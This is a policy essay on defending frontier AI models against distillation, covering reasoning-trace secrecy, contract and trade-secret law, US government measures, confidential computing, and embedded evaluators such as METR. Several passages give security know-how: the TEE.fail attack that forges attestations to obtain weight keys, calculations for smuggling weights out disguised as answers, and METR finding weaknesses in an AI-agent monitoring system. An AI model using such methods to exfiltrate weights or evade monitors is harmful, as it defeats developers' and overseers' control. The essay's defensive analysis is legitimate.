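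A summary may give customers enough warning in many cases, though they have to trust the provider to include the part that matters. Summaries also protect less than full secrecy, because copiers still get much of the trace's value. In OpenAI's own experiment, a student model trained on summaries scored 26.2 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking test, compared with 36.0 for one trained on full traces, and the student trained on summaries did better when both had to keep their reasoning short. A provider could show full traces from a single case, at almost no risk, to a known customer with a good reason to look, such as a hospital investigating a dangerous error.

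Altered traces would be worse for such an investigation than hidden ones. A hospital might read a trace rewritten to mislead a student model and blame the error on a step the original model never took. A changed answer would cause similar trouble, because the customer could not tell a deliberate distortion from an ordinary mistake. In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for copying without making the service worse for legitimate customers. The 4 points lost in Savani and colleagues' experiment show how hard that may be. A provider that uses such a method should at least tell customers and exempt those who test models for safety.

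Blocking copiers also costs the provider revenue. According to Xu Chao, Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of paid requests from distillers. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million. A company that tolerates copying therefore earns more in the short term than one that builds defences. Anthropic warns that copiers can also move to a less protected model, as Moonshot reportedly has.

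## What contracts, courts and governments can enforce

If a seemingly honest customer uses the outputs of a provider's model to train another model, the provider's only remaining protection is legal. That protection is strongest against customers who lie about who they are and weakest against people who bought the outputs from someone else.

### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover people using ChatGPT, bar them from using its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The company's agreement with business customers has nearly the same rule, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service", and give training a competing model as an example. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers to use the service "to develop models that compete with the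 Services".

OpenAI restricts what customers do with its models' output, whereas Anthropic and Google restrict why customers use the service. A firm that used Claude for ordinary work for three years and then trained a rival model on the answers it had saved could argue that it had never used Claude for that purpose. Anthropic's separate usage policy covers this case by requiring permission to train any model on Claude's answers.

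OpenAI and Anthropic also give customers ownership of their models' answers. A contract can still restrict how customers use those answers, but a developer that sues must rely on the contract, because it cannot claim that the customer took its property.

### What a breach would cost

Anthropic can act without going to court. It may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the rule, and it owes nothing for the harm this causes. It can also end any contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

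Getting compensation is harder. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, neither side can claim lost profits from the other, and neither owes more than the customer's fees for the previous twelve months. Such limits usually protect a supplier from its customers, but these also protect a customer that copies Anthropic's model. Suppose a health ministry pays $3 million a year under the same terms and copies a model, causing the developer to lose $2 billion. Even if the ministry were certain to be sued and lose, it would owe at most another $3 million on top of its fees, or 0.15 per cent of the developer's loss.

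OpenAI has protected itself better:

| | Anthropic, business customers | OpenAI, business customers (2025 version) | OpenAI, individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer claim lost profits? | No | Yes, for this breach | The terms do not rule it out |
| Most the customer can owe | Fees for the past 12 months | Payments for the past 12 months, with no limit for wilful misconduct or gross negligence | No limit stated |
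| Who decides disputes | An arbitrator in San Francisco or Dublin | An arbitrator | An arbitrator, unless the user opted out |

A business customer that knowingly broke OpenAI's rule by training a rival model would probably have committed wilful misconduct, so the limit on liability would not protect it. If laboratories bought ChatGPT subscriptions in bulk, as the American agencies allege, OpenAI's terms for individuals would apply to them.

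Anthropic's limit on damages may not protect customers who lied. California law governs its contracts with customers outside Europe, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) the state's supreme court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury, though it can for a simple breach of contract. A laboratory that used false names might owe full damages for fraud, while one that trained openly under its own name might owe only its fees.

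An arbitration award against a company in Beijing might be enforceable, because China has joined the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. Anthropic would first have to prove to an arbitrator that the company controlled the accounts, and a Chinese court could still refuse to enforce the award on grounds of public policy. Both developers can also ask a court to order a copier to stop. Such an order could hurt a company with American customers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

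### Whether a court would uphold the ban

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that AI developers could enforce the restrictions in their terms of use. They observe that developers had suspended accounts but had never sought damages or a court order for a breach, and they suspect that the companies had good reason to avoid testing the restrictions in court. Most model outputs have no copyright, and American federal law can override a contract claim that is effectively a copyright claim. They think bans on building competing models are even less likely to survive than bans on harmful uses.

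The precedents conflict. A developer would cite *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which a federal appeals court enforced a licence that barred the buyer of a telephone directory on CD from using it commercially, even though the listings were not protected by copyright.

A developer that proved copying with a watermark could still lose in court, for the same reason Genius lost *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, had planted a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern turned up in lyrics on Google. The court treated Genius's contract claim as a copyright claim, which Genius could not bring because it did not own the copyright in the lyrics.

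The developer could reply that its customers promised not to build a competing product, which goes beyond a promise not to copy text. This argument is reasonable and might succeed, but no court appears to have ruled on it for an AI model, so a developer that sued would risk a ruling that made its clause useless against everyone else.

### Buyers who agreed to nothing

A contract binds only the parties to it. If SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, as Anthropic says, it did not have to accept Anthropic's terms to get them. A vendor may not have accepted those terms either, if it bought the transcripts from an application that had logged its users' conversations.

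Anthropic's terms forbid customers from helping anyone else train a competing model, so the company could pursue a customer that knowingly sold transcripts for this purpose. It could also sue the buyer for inducing the customer to break its contract, but it would have to show that the buyer knew about the contract and meant to cause the breach. A buyer that found the files already on sale could argue that it did not induce the breach.

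### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright binds even people who have signed no contract, but American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Developers also transfer to their customers whatever rights they have in the answers. Anthropic makes this transfer only to customers who follow its terms, so it would keep any rights in text that someone collected to copy its model, though it probably has none if no human wrote the text.

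Even a valid copyright would protect only the wording of an answer, so anyone could still use the method behind it. A student model could, for example, learn from Claude to add the hour before the minutes without infringing it.

The most helpful ruling for developers is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025). Ross, a start-up, had trained a legal search tool on Westlaw's summaries of court rulings, intending to compete with Westlaw. A federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's fair use defence, and Ross appealed. But human editors wrote Westlaw's summaries, so a developer would first have to show that its model's output has a human author before the ruling could help it.

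The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information whether or not it has an author, as long as the information is valuable because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's answers can hardly be the developer's secret when the developer sells them to any customer who asks, and Anthropic's own terms classify answers as the customer's confidential information. The Act also allows reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made.

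A developer might still argue that a model's answers, taken in bulk, are a trade secret. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a rival used software to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that this could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. However, those quotes reproduced much of a secret database, whereas a distilled model only resembles the model whose answers it was trained on.

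Hidden reasoning traces have a much stronger claim to trade-secret protection, because providers encrypt them and copiers have to trick a model into revealing them. Ordinary transcripts contain at most a summary of the reasoning, which the provider chose to show. The Act also applies to a buyer who knew, or had reason to know, that the seller had obtained a secret improperly, so a laboratory that bought transcripts containing extracted traces might be liable even if it had never agreed to the developer's terms.

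### Computer misuse and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation, or to access parts of it that are off limits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who took money to search a number-plate database had not broken this law, because he was allowed to use the database and his reason for using it did not matter. A customer who buys a model's answers under its own name for a forbidden purpose is in much the same position.

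A banned laboratory that returns under false names is easier to prosecute or sue. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that a company broke the law by continuing to collect data after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. Stolen credentials make the case even simpler. Some of the campaigns Anthropic described in September used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

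According to CNAS, Microsoft sued the operators of a service in December 2024 for using stolen keys to resell access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. People used the service to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS cites the case as an example of how hard enforcement is, because resellers often work where the law is weakly enforced and can reopen under new names.

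CNAS adds that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud, the crime of obtaining money or property through lies sent electronically. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that a lie told to bring about a deal can be fraud even if the liar did not mean to cause a financial loss. That weakens a copier's defence that it paid full price, so the provider lost nothing. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers count as property.

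Prosecutors would need someone to put on trial, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that existing computer-misuse and trade-secret law is probably not enough against large, state-backed campaigns. That seems right for Chinese laboratories, although the same laws could deter an American or European reseller of model access.

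### Limits on pooling evidence

Companies that each see only part of a campaign could detect more by comparing records, but CNAS found that legal uncertainty slows them down.

Competition law is one reason AI companies hesitate to warn each other about distillers, since rivals that exchange information about customers may appear to be dividing up a market. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information should not raise this concern, and Congress added an exemption in 2015. But both measures were written to address break-ins and malware. Distillers, who train their own models on another model's outputs, typically abuse an ordinary commercial service, so companies cannot be sure that either measure covers sharing information about them.

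The other reason is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' communications. A provider may disclose content to protect its own "rights or property", but it is unsettled whether that lets Anthropic show OpenAI a suspicious prompt, particularly if the main purpose is to protect OpenAI. Providers may generally give account records, such as payment details and internet addresses, to another company, but not to the government without legal process.

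CNAS wants the two agencies to issue joint guidance that companies may share such records, along with hashes of prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text. Two companies that received the same prompt would get the same code and could discover the match without showing each other the prompt. Internet companies already use this method to find copies of terrorist material.

The method works less well for distillation, because changing a single word completely changes an ordinary hash. The copiers in Anthropic's example sent thousands of variations of one prompt. Companies could use hashes that stay similar when the text is similar, but those would reveal more about what customers wrote. Sharing payment details and internet addresses would probably be more useful.

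### What Washington has done

The White House memorandum of 23 April, NSTM-4, created no new offence. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the administration promised to promote information sharing, help companies detect extraction and work with them on ways to hold offenders to account. The joint advisory in September shared some of this information.

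*AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Washington policy institute IAPS, urges the White House to state which legal powers it intends to use. It suggests, among others, a 2022 law that allows sanctions for stealing American trade secrets. Under that law, the government would face the same difficulty as a developer in court, because it would have to explain what was secret about answers sold to the public.

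A bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would avoid that question with a new definition of the offence, which it calls a "model extraction attack" and defines by the unauthorised ways someone gains access to a model. The bill applies to companies linked to countries such as China and Russia, so it would not cover an American start-up that did the same thing. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, according to PolicyRisk. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to decide whether to add them to its Entity List, an export blacklist, and the president could freeze their American assets.

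The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April, but The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), shows no vote by the full House. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. In October, members of both parties proposed a milder bill that would have a federal standards agency write guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

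The administration could have blacklisted some of the laboratories without a new law. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June a government panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the administration still had not blacklisted any Chinese model company over distillation.

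In late November the Commerce Department blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies affiliated with Megaspeed, a data-centre business, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department said there was a risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to forbidden users. It did not say in the rule that any diversion had happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

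Chip controls have so far put more pressure on Chinese laboratories than any legal measure against distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Z.ai's plans as saying that the November rule on overseas data centres could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027. Safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model, but these came from American companies, not the government.

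### Why an API answer is not an export

American export rules cover goods, software and technology that leave the country or reach a foreign person. When someone in Shanghai sends a question to Claude, the chips and model weights stay where they are, and only the answer goes to Shanghai. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity is a service, not an export of the computer. CNAS wrote in June that the department still did not treat cloud computing or answers sent over an API as controlled items.

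An answer can be an exception because of its content. If a model returned restricted technical details of a missile part, those details would be controlled regardless of who or what wrote them. Correct reasoning about train times would not be controlled, even if someone copying the model wanted to train on it.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule applied to transfers of the weights, so it would not have treated each answer from a model as an export. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

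The position appears unchanged in December 2026. The November licence rule covers rented computing power, and a laboratory that buys answers from Claude is not renting the chips that produce them. CNAS wants Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate the use of controlled chips through cloud services and APIs.

The president could act sooner under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. CNAS proposes an order that would forbid American companies to give named laboratories access to their models, and would freeze the laboratories' assets if they carried on. The laboratories might reply that the Act does not let a president block the exchange of "information or informational materials". But the Treasury reads that exception as covering only material that already exists at the time of the deal, which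 would exclude answers a model generates on request.

Without such an order or a new law, a company on the Entity List may still be able to buy a model's answers lawfully from any American provider willing to sell them, even though it needs a licence to receive an American chip.

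## How outsiders can work with a model they cannot copy

Once outsiders have copied a model's weights, the developer cannot get them back, even by court order, so a developer that wants to share a model must first decide where to keep the weights. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a "copy problem" in which whoever receives information can usually pass it on, because nothing technical prevents it. A developer can avoid this problem by offering an API, which sends users the model's answers while the weights stay on its own servers. But the law may forbid a health ministry from sending patients' records to a company in California, in which case the model has to move closer to the records.

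### Where the model runs

| Place | Who could take the weights | Who could read users' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | The developer's staff, or hackers who get in | The developer |
| Cloud host | The host's administrators as well | The host, and the developer if the contract allows it |
| Sealed machine abroad | Anyone who breaks the hardware's protection | Nobody outside the machine, unless its software passes them on |
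| Guarded government site | The site's staff and the government that employs them | The government |

A ministry that uses the developer's servers has to trust the developer with its records. If the model instead runs at a government site in the ministry's country, the records stay there, but the developer has to trust the site's guards to stop anyone from copying the model.

Some developers have accepted the second arrangement. In May 2024 Microsoft put GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for American intelligence agencies. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for nuclear-weapons scientists to use. In August 2025 Google began selling Gemini to run on disconnected machines in customers' buildings, and named Singaporean government agencies among the early customers.

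A closed model can therefore run on a foreign government's premises. But Singapore is rich, well guarded and friendly with Washington. Belfield expects that even AI companies may need help from their country's intelligence services to withstand another state's hackers, and few health ministries could get such help.

### Inside a sealed machine

With confidential computing, the ministry could keep the machine in its own building but could not read the weights on it. The processor encrypts everything it stores in a reserved part of its memory and prevents even the machine's administrator from reading it.

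The developer first encrypts the weights and sends the file, which is useless without the key. When the ministry starts the machine, the processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded, so any change to the software would show up in the hash. The processor then signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip, producing what engineers call an attestation. The graphics chips, which do most of the model's computation, produce their own attestations.

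The developer checks the signatures against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of a program it has approved. If both checks pass, it sends the key that decrypts the weights. An administrator could intercept this message, so the developer encrypts it with a one-time public key that the sealed program created and included in the attestation. Only that program can open the message, and it then decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

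A doctor's software asks for the same attestation before it sends anything. It then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed program. Over this connection, it sends the details of a consultation and gets a clinical note back. The ministry's administrators can see when each message passed and how long it was, but not what it contained.

Bluemke and colleagues point out that this kind of proof also lets users confirm that their answers come from the model they expect. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of secretly relaying requests, which a customer with such a proof could have caught.

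An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program is safe. A program that saved every patient's record would pass the check if the developer had approved it. The ministry and the developer therefore both need to read the code, or trust an inspector who has, to check that it doesn't leak the ministry's records or the developer's weights.

The ministry could also train the model inside the machine. It would send in its records encrypted, and the program would produce an adapter, a small file of adjustments that works only with the original weights. The ministry could choose the records and the settings but not supply its own training code, since that code could copy the weights out of the machine.

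Sealing prevents the developer from reading prompts to look for misuse or copying. The developer could put a classifier inside the sealed program that sends out only warnings. But that classifier would cover only one machine's traffic, and the developer has caught large copying campaigns mainly by comparing many accounts.

### What can break the seal

A sealed machine is most vulnerable to people with physical access to it. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for under $1,000, fitted it between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted traffic. From the recordings they worked out secret keys, including the one Intel's server processors use to sign attestations.

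Someone with that key can forge an attestation for an unprotected machine, and the developer would then send it the key that decrypts the weights. The researchers showed that the same forgery also defeats the protection on Nvidia's graphics chips. Intel and AMD do not promise to stop such physical attacks.

A sealed machine in an unguarded building is therefore a poor place for a valuable model. In a guarded building the seal is still worth having, because a dishonest employee would need expertise and time alone with the hardware. Suppose sealing cut each operator's yearly chance of losing the weights from 2 per cent to 0.2. With twelve independent operators, the chance of at least one leak would fall from 22 per cent to

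$$1 - 0.998^{12} \approx 0.024$$

or about 2.4 per cent. The operators would not really be independent, though, because they would probably all use the same chips, and one newly discovered flaw could expose all twelve copies in the same week. The developer could refuse to send keys to machines without the latest repairs, but it could not undo a theft that had already happened.

The protection slows a model only slightly. Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, tested Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024 and found that the protection slowed most ordinary queries by less than 7 per cent, and that the slowdown was close to zero for the largest model tested. Most of the delay comes from moving encrypted data into the chip, and this is a smaller share of the total time for a large model because it spends much longer computing. Each model tested fitted on one chip, but a leading model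 needs several, and the data passing between them needs protection too.

The dedicated hardware adds more to the ministry's expenses than the lost speed does. A server with eight suitable chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, and the ministry pays for it even at night, when a shared service would give the chips to another customer. Several ministries could share a server, but some would then be sending their records abroad again.

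### How long it would take to smuggle out the weights

Stealing a model means moving a very large file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. An ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer it in about 13 minutes.

The developer can make this much harder by allowing the machine to send out nothing except answers, and only so many a day. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so a service that returns a billion tokens a day sends about 4 gigabytes. A thief who had taken over the machine and was sending the weights out disguised as answers would need

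$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{GB}}{4\ \text{GB per day}} = 250\ \text{days}$$

Every user would get gibberish during that time. If the thief hid the weights in one answer out of a hundred to avoid notice, the theft would take 68 years. A ministry that produces 200,000 notes a day, at 300 tokens each, sends only 0.24 gigabytes a day, so the theft would take more than eleven years even if the thief used every note.

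A thief could halve this time by compressing the weights to half a byte each, at some loss of quality. A busier service would also leak the weights faster, and at 10 billion tokens a day the full file would take 25 days. The developer should therefore base the daily limit on the file's size and enforce it with a separate device, so that a thief who controls the main machine cannot raise it.

None of this stops a customer from training another model on the answers, which can take far less text than rebuilding the weights.

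Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, put this limit in mathematical form. They want to let people download a model that works properly only when its owner approves each request. Anyone with the file could find and delete a simple permission check, so they propose building the check so deeply into the model's calculations that removing it would ruin the model. They prove that this would work if a very strong method of scrambling programs, called indistinguishability obfuscation, could handle such models. They expect the full version to take years of research. The version they have built instead uses hidden fingerprints to detect cheating afterwards and financial penalties to punish it.

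Even the ideal version would leak through approved answers. A copier can come close to the original model, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after collecting

$$N \ge C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

answers. Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error the copier will accept, $d$ measures how complex the copier's type of model is, and $C$ is a constant. For a given type of model, halving the acceptable error takes four times as many answers. The result assumes that the copier's type of model is able to match the original exactly, and nobody knows the constant for a real language model. It therefore cannot tell a developer how many answers are safe to give out, but it does mean that no seal around the weights removes the need to limit and watch the answers.

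### Computing on encrypted data

Confidential computing requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer. Two methods from cryptography would remove that requirement.

With homomorphic encryption, the ministry encrypts a patient's record and sends it to the developer. The developer's computer runs the model on the encrypted record without decrypting it, and returns an encrypted note that only the ministry can open. The weights stay with the developer, which cannot read the record.

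Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. A weight of 7 could be split into 12, −9 and 4, with three organisations holding one piece each. If they also hold pieces of a second number, each can add its two pieces, and the three results will add up to the sum of the two secret numbers. Multiplication is harder because the organisations have to exchange messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every token.

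Bluemke and colleagues observed in 2023 that homomorphic encryption requires a lot of computation even for fairly simple tasks, while multi-party computation requires less computation but many more messages between the parties. That year, a multi-party system called PUMA needed about five minutes to produce one token from a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, generating a 300-token clinical note would take 25 hours. Later systems are faster, but a model with a trillion weights is more than a hundred times larger than the one PUMA ran.

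Multi-party methods are already practical for a much smaller secret, the key that decrypts the weights. Three institutions could each hold a piece of the key to a guarded site's model, so that none could decrypt it alone. Bluemke and colleagues suggest this kind of shared control for especially sensitive models.

### Why evaluators need more than answers

Safety evaluators already get deeper access to models than ordinary customers do, so their experience is the best available evidence of whether a developer can give outsiders such access without losing its secrets.

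To find out what a thief could do with stolen weights, testers have to be able to do the same things, including training the model further to remove its refusals. Belfield thinks government testers may need the weights themselves. Evaluators also need to study models that a company uses internally but has never released, and to examine how the company controls them, which they can't do by sending questions to a public product like ChatGPT. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, spent three weeks inside OpenAI with another group, Redwood Research. They found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

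METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces. The companies showed METR what they hide from paying customers, which suggests that they hide it mainly to prevent copying and will make exceptions for someone they know.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

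METR used to need Anthropic's permission to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). They work in the company's offices on its equipment, and it can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some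 of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal figures on test scores, computing and headcount. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Because METR was not collecting a model's answers, the main risk to Anthropic was that its research methods would leak.

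With this access, METR reached conclusions that outsiders could not have reached. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

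### What Anthropic kept back

The public can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR's agreement let it say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

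A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing material. She accepted that this made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose evidence is hidden. METR has a partial answer, since readers at least know where evidence has been withheld. Anthropic could go further without publishing its methods by letting a second qualified group, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, read the withheld evidence in confidence and say whether it reaches the same conclusions.

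Anthropic also controls what evaluators see. Bot Mutiny reports that halfway through the project, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject. Outsiders cannot tell whether the check would have embarrassed Anthropic or reassured people.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR. This objection is hard to answer while the arrangement remains voluntary, since a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

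### Who pays the evaluators

METR took no money from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. In August it said it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need Anthropic as a customer, but it still needs the company's cooperation. It acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

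METR also has personal ties to AI companies. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant in the same position would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

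Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a second reason not to alarm its clients.

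OpenAI has divided the work among more organisations. In November 2026 it announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Having four assessors would make it harder for OpenAI to silence criticism by falling out with one. But narrow scopes might prevent any one assessor from seeing the whole company.

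METR now works inside both companies. It can notice when one takes a precaution that the other lacks, but it also knows secrets that each wants to keep from the other. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, because an overseer learns enough to do harm and then needs an overseer of its own.

Outsiders may try to steal those secrets too. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and spent a large amount of credit on public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive either time. Anthropic lowers this risk by having the METR team work on company equipment, which reduces the need to take confidential files elsewhere.

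A ministry's engineers could work under similar terms. Two or three of them could spend a few months at the developer's office, using its computers to adapt the clinical-notes model, and go home without the weights. The thousands of doctors who would later use the model could not all work from the developer's office, so they would still need an API or a sealed machine.

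## How an international body could pass on benefits without the secrets

A body that bought access to AI models for many countries, such as the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues propose, could choose how much of a model to pass on. Doctors who want help with clinical notes, for example, don't need a model that can also write computer programs and solve physics problems. The body could give its members finished results, a tool that does one job, a general interface or the weights themselves. Each successive form lets members do more with the model but also copy more of it.

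### Four things to distribute

The body's own staff might use a model to find candidate drugs for a neglected disease or to repair security flaws in hospital software. Members would get the list of drugs or the repaired code and never query the model. A 50-page report contains roughly 33,000 tokens, far too little text to train a general model, so members would probably argue about ownership more than secrecy. For a joint AI safety project, Ho and colleagues suggest publishing the findings that matter for safety and letting members jointly own other valuable inventions or license them cheaply. They cite the physics laboratory CERN as an example to follow. The drawback is that the staff would choose the problems, and they might know little about what a rural clinic needs.

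A narrow service, which answers only one kind of question, can solve what Bluemke and colleagues call a "bundling problem". Someone who shows a driving licence to prove their age also reveals their name and address. Similarly, a radiographer who gets general access to a model to help read chest X-rays also gets its abilities in programming and physics. A tool that returned only one of 20 diagnoses would reveal much less. A choice among 20 equally likely answers carries $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits, so a million diagnoses hold about half a megabyte of information. A million general answers of 1,000 tokens each fill about 4,000 megabytes.

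A member could still copy the tool. It already has the X-rays, and a million of them labeled with the tool's diagnoses would make a good training set. But the developer would lose only the sales of one product and would keep its lead in AI. The developer could also slow the copying by having the tool return "likely" or "unlikely" instead of exact probabilities, which are more useful for training a copy. The body would have to stop users from reaching the general model behind the tool, which it could do with a filter that blocks everything except the 20 diagnoses.

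General query access lets members find uses that the international body didn't anticipate. A nurse could put a discharge letter into plain language, and an official could check a budget. Members could also collect the model's answers on any subject and use them to train a copy, so this form of access needs the most safeguards.

With the weights, a ministry could retrain the model, run it when the internet fails and keep using it after a dispute with the supplier. But it could also copy the whole model, so a developer would probably share the weights only if they stayed in a guarded building or sealed hardware, or if the model was too old to be worth protecting. Ho and colleagues note that some safety research needs weights but may not need the latest model. An older model might also be good enough for a ministry that wants to train it in a neglected language.

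| What the body distributes | What members gain | What a member could copy | Safeguard it most needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished results | Solutions to problems the staff chose | The result, as intended | Agreed ownership and a check for dangerous content |
| Narrow service | Help with one task | The tool, given enough of its answers | A filter that allows only the expected answers |
| General query access | Help with almost anything | Training examples on any subject | Verified users and control of transcripts |
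| Weights | Independence from the supplier | The whole model | A guarded site, sealed hardware or an older model |

### How quickly transcripts add up

Suppose 50 ministries each send 20,000 requests a day through the general interface. If the answers average 1,000 tokens, the model returns a billion tokens a day. For comparison, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens, or 800,000 examples at an assumed 8,000 tokens each. CNAS cites the same figure to show how large the copying campaigns were. Members that pooled all their transcripts (the requests and answers) would match it in

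$$\frac{6.4\ \text{billion tokens}}{1\ \text{billion tokens per day}} = 6.4\ \text{days}$$

The examples turned out to average about 5,400 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion, so the members would need less than five days.

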